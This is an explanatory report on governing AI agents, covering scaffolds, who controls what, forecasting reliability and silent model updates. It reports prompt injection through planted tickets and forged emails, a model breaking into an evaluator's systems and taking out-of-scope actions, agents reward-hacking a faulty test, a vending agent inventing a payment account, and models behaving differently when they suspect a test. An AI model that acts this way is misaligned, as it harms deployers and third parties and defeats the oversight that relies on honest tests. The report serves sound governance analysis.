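# Governing AI agents whose actions cannot be forecast and whose behaviour changes without notice

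## AI agents and the organisations that build, update and use them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools, with limited human supervision. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that takes text in and returns text. A chatbot writes an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also search a database, send an email or move money, then use the result to choose its next action. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

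Organisations already govern software by testing it before they rely on it, restricting what it may access and recording who used it for what. All three are harder with agents, because nobody can predict everything an agent will do and the company that supplies the model can change it while the agent is in use.

Good figures on how many organisations use agents are hard to find because official surveys tend to count all kinds of AI together. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, breaks business use down into categories such as language models, image processing and robotics, but has none for agents. Finance has better figures than most industries. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) puts the share of financial firms already experimenting with agents at 52%, and *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary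 of a global survey, puts the share past the pilot stage at around 21%. Across British business, the UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about one business in a hundred. Its fieldwork ran from February to May 2025. The share using AI of any kind had doubled to 32% a year later, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026), so the figure for agents is probably well out of date.

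### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model cannot pay a bill on its own. It needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that turns the model into an agent by giving it instructions, memory and tools. A tool is any ordinary software, such as a database query or an email program, that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it.

A manufacturing company, for example, uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent has access to the accounts department's email, can read and amend supplier records (such as agreed prices and bank details), and can send money from the company's account through a payment tool. The company licensed the scaffold from a software firm, and the scaffold connects over the internet to a model running on another firm's servers. An invoice for £4,200 arrives from a packaging supplier, and the agent deals with it as follows.

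1. The scaffold assembles a text. This contains the standing instructions (pay invoices that are due and match an order), a description of each tool, the new email, and a record of anything the agent has done so far.
2. The scaffold sends the text to the model, and the model returns a proposed action: look up this supplier in the records.
3. The scaffold checks that the proposal has a form it can use and that the agent may use that tool. Then it runs the lookup, under a login that the company has given it.
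4. The scaffold adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The model proposes the next action, perhaps a payment of £4,200 to the account on file.
5. The loop repeats until the model returns a closing message instead of an action, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The model only produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as a payment from a bank account. The model therefore determines what the agent tries to do, while the scaffold and the logins it uses determine what the agent can do, so a change to any of them changes the agent.

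Real agents usually also have a longer-term memory and a set of guardrails. The memory holds notes, past conversations or documents that the scaffold stores and puts back into the text on later tasks. The guardrails are checks that the developer tells the agent to apply to its own behaviour. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the full chain of steps on one task an execution path, and they have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

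Companies automated invoices long before language models existed, using programs that make a fixed series of calls: read the invoice, match it to an order, queue the payment. A programmer wrote that series down, and an auditor can read it. An AI agent has no such series until it has run, because the model chooses each step based on the results so far. The same agent may take a different path through the same task on another day.

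Whether a step does harm can also depend on the steps before it. Suppose an agent receives an email with new bank details, apparently from the packaging supplier. The agent reads the email, updates the supplier record, and pays the invoice to the new account. The company permits each of these actions, and each is usually harmless. But if the email is forged, taking them in that order results in a familiar kind of invoice fraud. Kaptein and colleagues make the same point with a database query and an outgoing email. Either is harmless alone, but an agent that reads confidential data and then writes to an outsider may have leaked it, and inspecting just one of the steps will not reveal the leak.

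### Who can see and change what

Four parties are involved in that £4,200 payment. The provider is the company that develops the model and usually serves it to others. The scaffold developer writes the software around the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, here the manufacturer. The affected third party, here the packaging supplier, is affected by what the agent does and may not know that an agent is involved.

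| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model's training and test results; the text that goes into and comes out of the model, within the limits its contracts set | The model itself, the filters around it and the software that serves it |
| Scaffold developer | Its own code and tests; records of the agent's runs, if it hosts them or the deployer shares them | Instructions, tools, memory, guardrails and the choice of model |
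| Deployer | Its own mailbox, supplier records and bank statements; whatever logs the scaffold keeps | The task, the agent's logins and spending limits, which acts need a person's consent, and whether the agent runs at all |
| Affected third party | The payment or email that reaches it | Nothing in the system, though its own emails and invoices become text that the model reads |

One firm can fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplied both the model and the scaffold for Operator, and a manufacturer with its own programmers could write its own scaffold. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, makes similar distinctions between model providers, system providers and deployers.

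An outsider, such as the supplier, can steer the agent without a login or a contract, because the scaffold puts the outsider's words into the same text as the company's instructions. Kaptein and colleagues describe a case in which a customer-service agent retrieves a support ticket, follows instructions planted in it and discloses account data. A forged email about bank details works on the invoice agent in much the same way.

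No party in the table fully understands the agent and its risks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that model providers have most of the technical expertise and resources, while scaffold developers and deployers better understand the setting in which the agent works. Better disclosure by providers would narrow this gap but not close it, because providers cannot fully anticipate the risks that arise only once someone combines the model with a particular scaffold, set of tools and workplace.

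In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending business in its office, choosing stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. Claude found the specialty drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and finished the month with a loss. Some months later Anthropic tried again with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices were much better. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are too few to support a general conclusion, but Anthropic had every means of testing its own model, and the good results in its offices still did not carry over to the Journal's.

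The table also omits the bank behind the payment tool and the firm that hosts the company's email, though the agent cannot work without their services. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that makers of such tools are neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's Act, so the flow of information between them and the other parties is left mostly to private contracts. They call the result a "many-hands problem", in which several parties shape what the agent does but none has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. Still more parties are involved if the packaging supplier sends its invoices through an agent of its own.

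How much this matters depends on who ends up managing the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software companies in the United States have at times pushed that work on to their customers, and they warn that it is done less well when the party responsible has no practical control. The manufacturer is in some danger of ending up in that position. It can shut the agent off or cut its spending limit, which gives it real but blunt control, but it cannot look inside the model and may not learn that the model has changed.

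### Three assumptions behind the governance of software

When a company buys an accounting package, its controls rest on three assumptions: that the product it tested is the product in use, that somebody can list the product's possible actions in advance, and that a human chooses each consequential action. Gardhouse and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as making similar assumptions, namely that an AI system has clear bounds at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that it affects the world through human users.

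None of these three assumptions was ever strictly true. Online accounting software changes overnight, large programs contain faults that no tester foresaw, and standing orders go out while staff are asleep. But the assumptions were accurate enough for companies to base their controls on them, and each is less reliable for an AI agent.

**The product tested may not be the product in use.** A company can check that the version number on the test report for its accounting package matches the version it runs, and it can often test a new version before installing it. Model providers offer something similar in the snapshot, a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. Many also offer an alias, a model name that stays the same while the provider changes the snapshot it points to. An agent that uses an alias can therefore start to behave differently although the deployer has changed nothing.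 If the provider does not publicly disclose a change that materially affects behaviour (a silent update), the deployer's test report describes a system that is no longer running. The scaffold developer can cause the same problem by rewriting the instructions or replacing a tool.

**Nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions beforehand.** With the accounting package, a tester can work through the menus, and an administrator can grant or refuse each function to each member of staff. With the invoice agent, the company can list the three tools, but not the sequences in which the agent will use them or the emails it will write. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at the design stage, because it has no single behaviour. The possibilities grow if the agent can write and run code, since it could then write a program that sends email directly, bypassing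 the email tool that the company monitors. In March 2026 they called this an emerging concern, because most agents then used in companies could not run code without constraint. Denying the agent access to payments still prevents it from paying anyone, but also prevents it from doing its job.

**An agent chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that a person sets.** In most finance departments, people make the consequential choices. A clerk selects the invoice and a manager releases the money, and even automatic payments follow a rule that somebody wrote to pick the payee, the sum and the date. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether any platform will do, when the agent should come back for consent or whether it may hand part of the work to other agents. "Pay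 the invoices that are due" seems much safer, but it doesn't specify what to do when a supplier's bank details change the day before payment. For such cases, a company can have the scaffold stop and issue an approval request, so that a person must allow a particular action before the agent takes it. Each request takes some of the staff time that the company bought the agent to save.

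## How far an agent's actions can be forecast

A manufacturer that uses an agent to pay invoices cannot list every sequence of steps the agent might take, but it can forecast a good deal. It might forecast the outcome (whether the agent will pay a £4,200 invoice correctly), the exact steps (which records the agent will look up and which emails it will send), the rate of failure (how many of next month's 400 invoices it will get wrong) or the worst case (the most money the company could lose in a single incident).

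Each kind of forecast needs its own evidence. A company with good records may know that the agent gets about one invoice in a hundred wrong, without knowing which one. The same records are little help in forecasting the worst case, because the company cannot tell from a hundred small overpayments whether the agent would ever send the whole balance to a fraudster.

### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

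The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. They still had good reason to expect it to win. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI theory reference Arbital, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes more certain of the result and less certain of the next move.

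In one thought experiment, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second program picks its moves at random using those probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet he expects Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. He bases this on what he knows of Deep Blue's goal and skill, and could not have worked it out by adding up his forecasts of single moves. If Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it is probably a strong one that he missed, whereas an unexpected move by the random program is probably a blunder.

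Chess suits this reasoning unusually well because its rules are fixed and checkmate is an exact goal. "Pay the invoices that are due" is vaguer, and the invoice agent is not obviously better at the job than a good clerk. The manufacturer can be confident about the outcome only if the agent is competent and pursues the goal the company meant. If the goal is slightly wrong, a more capable agent will reach the wrong result more reliably.

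In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the chess argument into an impossibility proof about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition nobody is, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

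Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. The proof rules out less than this conclusion suggests. Step 2 assumes that the person predicts without help, but someone who knows almost nothing about chess can predict Deep Blue's move by running a copy of it on the same position. This method works less well for agents, because a second run may go differently from the first. Step 3 assumes that the person can predict everything the system does, but someone who could predict it only within one narrow job would not need to match its general intelligence.

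Yampolskiy also says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and compares it to physics, where one can usually predict the outcome of a process without tracking each atom. Forecasters can therefore still predict failure rates and many outcomes, though not the exact steps a system will take if it is superintelligent.

The vending agent that sold metal cubes at a loss was not superintelligent, yet its owners failed to predict what it would do. Yampolskiy also notes that a system less competent than a person may still surprise people if it searches among options they would not consider. But most of the difficulty in predicting the agents that companies use today has more ordinary causes.

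### Why an agent does not repeat itself

**An agent's goal does not determine how the agent will pursue it.** The agent may take different paths through the same task, which usually does not matter. Occasionally it finds one that nobody had thought to forbid. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accidentally set a model an impossible test, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

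Vague instructions also make agents less reliable in routine work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of a set of office and web tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for roughly two tasks in five. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what would count as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 61% to 67%, and for the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 only from 36% to 38%. A company would have to work out for itself what it would object to, without the grading code that the researchers could read for each task.

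**Randomness enters each run.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. One different word early on can lead the agent to take different actions. Removing this randomness does not always make an agent more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller models with the software set to always pick the most likely piece, and without the small rounding differences that arise when a server handles many requests at once. Two became more reliable, but the third got worse, and the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell from 22% to 17%. All three still failed on some tasks that they had solved on another run. Giving each agent a fixed plan to reuse did not consistently help either. Without randomness, an agent can also repeat the same mistake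 on every run.

**The surroundings change.** The same researchers changed the look of the desktop in ways that didn't affect the task. The share of tasks that Claude solved in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's share fell by less, a drop that chance could explain, and Kimi's hardly changed. An invoice agent's surroundings are much less stable, since suppliers redesign their invoices, staff rename folders and outsiders write the emails it reads.

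**An agent's competence is uneven.** In Anthropic's first vending-machine trial, the agent quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee had asked for, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A person who can track down an importer of Dutch chocolate milk can usually be expected to notice an easy $85 profit and to know where the shop's money goes. Employers rely on this link between abilities when they judge from an interview how someone will do the rest of the job, but the same inference is much weaker for an agent.

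On the night of 31 March 2025 the agent began to present itself as a human being, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later returned to normal. Anthropic could not establish what had caused the episode or how the agent had recovered.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent in the second trial traded better but remained poor at noticing when something was wrong. The agent and its supervisor, a chief-executive agent, were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, the agent tried to hire a member of staff as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Andon Labs, which helped run the trials, already tested models in a simulated vending business, but Anthropic concluded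 that simulations "only get you so far".

These are anecdotes from one small business, and many of the customers were trying to trick the agent. Anthropic had invited the Wall Street Journal's reporters to try, so the free goods they obtained are better evidence of how the agent handles attacks than of how it would handle ordinary customers. But an invoice agent will meet some attackers too.

**Other agents influence an agent's behaviour.** Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, found evidence of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, published as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing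 code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups.

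The agents cheated partly because they treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a sentence to the instructions to tell agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen a cheat. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had neither the sentence nor an example. Agents also learned how to cheat from the record, even when the cheats in it had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that had already been accepted in the record.

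In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not always persist. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test instead of cheating in all 84 cases where it was shown a cheat that had been accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one broken test, so the 94% rate should not be expected among agents that process invoices, even if they are exposed to cheating. Observations outside the laboratory are more modest. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, in which one agent found a loophole in the checker and its fraudulent proofs spread to others through a shared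 library. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the strength of the spread is unclear in another incident, involving OpenAI's agents, because those that found the message board where exploits circulated were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Still, Vaid's result suggests that testing agents one at a time can mislead. A company could measure a failure rate of 7%, then connect the same agent to a shared record and find that the rate no longer applies.

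### Measuring reliability

The fullest attempt to measure these problems is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, switched off the random choice of text.

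The four dimensions of reliability come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability here means that the agent's own confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety means that its failures do limited harm.

| Dimension | What Rabanser and colleagues did | How newer models compared with older ones |
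|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs | Barely better; success on a given task still varied from run to run |
| Robustness | Reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail at a rate of 20%, changed data formats | Modest gains with rewording; most models, old and new, already coped with faults and new formats |
| Predictability | Had the agent rate its confidence after each task | Average confidence much closer to average success; picking out its own failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
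| Safety | Had a language model check each run for broken rules | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds were still the most common |

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They left out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a good average. Over the two years of model releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy improved a great deal on both.

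Under their measure of consistent outcomes, a task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the agent's score is the mean over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)².

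An agent that fails all five times also scores 1. This is reasonable because a company that knows an agent will fail a task can give the task to somebody else. A task that the agent completes three times out of five causes more trouble, because the agent may happen to succeed during a pilot. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but with only five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because some sets of runs will be lopsided by chance.

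Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more between runs. They also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal for the invoice agent, because checking bank details is of little use after the payment has been made.

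Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on every invoice and pays 80% of them correctly. Its confidence is accurate on average but does not help a clerk decide which invoices to check. To send only the doubtful cases to a person, the company needs an agent that is less confident about the invoices it gets wrong. On the GAIA benchmark, some of the most recent models had become worse at this.

The study used only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each. That is a narrow basis for judging agents in general, and another scaffold might have produced different results. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors that may do better. But accuracy improved rapidly over two years covered by the study, and a buyer would have been wrong to assume that consistency had kept pace.

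### Many runs in a row

A success rate that sounds high can be inadequate for repeated work. If an agent has a 90% chance of handling each invoice correctly, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting eight in a row right is about 43% (0.9⁸). To have a 95% chance of getting all eight right, it would need a 99.4% success rate per invoice. Even at 99.9%, it would have about a one-in-three chance of making at least one mistake in a month of 400 invoices.

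The calculation assumes that every invoice is equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. The GPT-5 agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested succeeded in about 58% of single runs. With the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only 19% of them in all three runs. It solved 45%, because it nearly always succeeded at some tasks and almost never at others.

A 90% success rate could describe two different invoice agents. One has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice. The other never fails on invoices in pounds but always fails on those in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the total. The company can make the second agent almost perfectly reliable by giving the foreign invoices to a clerk. With the first, it has to check every invoice or accept the losses. It can tell which agent it has by running the same invoices several times, since the average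 over single runs is 90% for both.

The reliability an agent needs also depends on who acts on the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the manufacturer tests its agent on 300 invoices and the agent gets every one right. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean four wrong payments a month on 400 invoices. At that rate, the chance of no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99^300, or roughly 5%, which is not low enough to rule the rate out by the usual statistical standard. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that a test without a failure cannot rule out is three divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate of one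 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the test invoices would have to be typical of those the company receives.

The arithmetic also counts all failures as equal and puts no bound on the worst one. Severe failures may cluster in situations that the test does not include. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million records of model runs after its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The search found four such cases, all from tests built by the same partner, in which a mistake had connected the models to the open internet. In a separate UK AISI evaluation, where testers had switched internet access on deliberately, the Claude Mythos 5 model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment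 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A rate averaged over every situation would have greatly underestimated how often this happened in that evaluation.

Engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood by extrapolating from the largest floods in a few decades of records. A company could try the same with an agent if it graded each test run by how close it came to disaster instead of marking it pass or fail. It might record, for example, the largest sum the agent proposed to send to an unverified account. This gets more information out of a small test. The extrapolation fails if the worst case has a different cause from the near misses. For example, an agent that has only ever overpaid by small amounts might send a much larger sum when a skilled fraudster deceives it.

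### Models that suspect a test

Every calculation so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. This is now doubtful because models often recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a pre-release evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developer intends).

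A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently as a result. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points to a narrower figure from Anthropic's own audit of the same model. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, the choices changed. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether to adjust the audit's other results up or down, or by how much.

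A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, but it can also behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the UK AISI incident by rebuilding the original evaluation as a simulation. They found that the model frequently reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as unreal. This seems right, because the same reasoning led the original model to target real people.

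Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether that reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A deployer can expect some of the improvement to carry over to real work if it came from training, but little if it came from awareness of being tested.

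These doubts apply even to the most elaborate forecasts of the worst case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Anthropic judged the risk low, but it noted, among other limitations, that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as they grew larger.

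METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought less of its monitoring than they would have from the public evidence alone. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

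If a forecast of low risk rests on an agent's limited ability, it has to be redone for each more capable model, whereas a forecast based on proven safeguards might still hold.

### Employees and markets are unpredictable too

Companies hire clerks without being able to list in advance everything they will do, and pension funds buy shares without knowing tomorrow's prices. They manage with spending limits, second signatures, insurance and a rough idea of how often things go wrong, and one might ask why agents need anything more.

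Much of this also applies to agents. In the second vending trial, one of the most effective changes was to make the agent follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Anthropic compared this to the checklists that save employees from common mistakes. Vaid's agents copied accepted cheats much as people copy rule-breaking that their group tolerates. Agents are also easier to test than employees, since a company can give an agent the same invoice 300 times in an afternoon and count the mistakes. Employers cannot predict everything their staff will do, so insisting on predicting an agent's every step before using it holds the agent to a stricter standard.

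The comparison does not hold for how failures combine. Fifty clerks have different blind spots, so a forged email that deceives one may well make the next suspicious, whereas fifty agents built on the same model may all accept it. Anthropic raised this concern after the first vending trial, and a small example occurred in the second. The supervising agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, and it approved the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. A second approval adds little protection if both approvers make the same mistakes. For the same reason, dividing invoices among fifty copies of one agent does not protect a company in the way that diversification protects an investor.

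An agent's track record is also weaker evidence of future behaviour than a person's. Ten years of careful work by a clerk is good evidence about the eleventh, because the clerk is still the same person. An agent's record is evidence about the particular model, scaffold and tools that produced it, and the provider may have replaced the model since.

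## How an agent's behaviour changes after an update

Replacing the model is only one of the ways in which an update can change the invoice agent.

### Where a change can occur

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a released system into three layers. Changes at the model layer alter the trained model, and changes at the system layer alter what surrounds it, such as its instructions and filters. At the surface layer, the same model name can refer to different things in different products, such as a chatbot and the API (the connection through which a scaffold sends text to a model). The table divides these layers further.

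| What changes | Who can change it | Does the model's name change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The provider, or a deployer that runs its own copy of an open-weights model (one that anybody can download) | A new snapshot has a new identifier, but an alias stays the same |
| Numerical precision, the number of digits the computer keeps | Whoever runs the model, either the provider or a hosting firm | Usually not |
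| System prompt, the standing instructions | The scaffold developer, or the provider in its own products | No |
| Safety filters | The provider or a hosting firm | No |
| Routing, the choice of model or server for each request | The provider or a hosting firm | Usually not |
| Tools, and the documents the agent retrieves | The scaffold developer, the deployer and the makers of the tools | No |
| Reasoning budget, how much the model may write while working out its next action | The scaffold developer or provider, sometimes the user | No |
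| The product the user sees | The company that sells it | Often the user sees only a family name, such as "GPT-5" |

The Chinese provider DeepSeek, for example, kept the alias deepseek-chat while changing the model behind it in ten releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek listed these updates in its release notes, so they were not silent.

Differences between hosts are harder to see. A firm that hosts an open-weights model can round the weights to fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and may alter its answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the compressed format it uses to serve OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Microsoft's Azure also applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on which service a company uses.

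Asking for a snapshot instead of an alias protects a deployer against new weights but does little against anything else in the table.

### How a small change grows over a long task

Suppose an update makes the agent choose a different action at one step in a hundred. Someone who tests single steps will find a 1% difference, which is easy to miss. But if a task takes 50 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of changing, about 40% of tasks will contain at least one different action (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). After the first different action, the model's input will differ at every later step, because the scaffold adds each result to it.

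Most of these detours are harmless because the agent still pays the right supplier, but some are not. Suppose an agent looks up a supplier and finds that the bank details differ from last month's. It used to write a message saying that they needed checking, but the scaffold developer has since told it to keep its messages short, and it now writes nothing. Three steps later, the model has no reminder of the mismatch and proposes the payment.

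A single switch of model can also affect the rest of a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of one model that have the same weights, but Fable has extra safety filters. On a set of 89 programming tasks, a filter stopped Fable in 20.9% of runs, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over for the rest of the task. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88%. The average gap was modest because Opus 4.8 is also good at these tasks, scoring 82.7% on its own. A deployer would see fewer switches than this if its work rarely triggers the filters, and more if its work resembles hacking.

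### An early measurement

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In their best-known result, the March version of GPT-4 correctly classified 84% of 1,000 numbers as prime or composite, while the June version classified only 51% correctly.

The objection is that much of GPT-4's apparent collapse in mathematical ability came from the format of its answers and the make-up of the test. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, in answers averaging 638 characters. In June, its answers averaged about four characters, the length of "[No]", and it called about 99% of the numbers composite. This earned about half marks because half of the numbers were composite. Calling nearly every number composite would have earned almost nothing on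 a test made up only of primes and almost full marks on one made up only of composites.

When GPT-4 was not asked to think step by step, the March version got only 60% of the prime-number questions right. The main change was that the June version skipped the working. It also skipped the working when counting numbers with a certain property within a short range, and its accuracy on that task fell from 84% to 35%. The counting task did not have a yes-or-no answer, so the balance of primes and composites cannot explain the whole pattern.

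Format also contributed to GPT-3.5's improvement on the prime test, from 50% to 76%. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct "Yes", which counted as wrong. In the programming tests, Chen and colleagues accepted only code that ran exactly as delivered, so a correct program with stray formatting around it failed.

The objection is right about ability, but that does little to help a company whose agent stops working after an update. If the update makes the model add explanatory text around its proposed actions, the scaffold's format check may reject every action, and the invoices will go unpaid however accurately the model reads them.

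The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time under separate identifiers. It measured the changes a deployer would see when switching from one to the other, but it does not show that either snapshot changed while in use.

### Faults that nobody meant to introduce

In August and September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's models made some of their answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so the fault often affected the same users repeatedly. About 30%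 of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud, which also offers Sonnet 4, no more than 0.18% of requests to the model were misrouted at any point.

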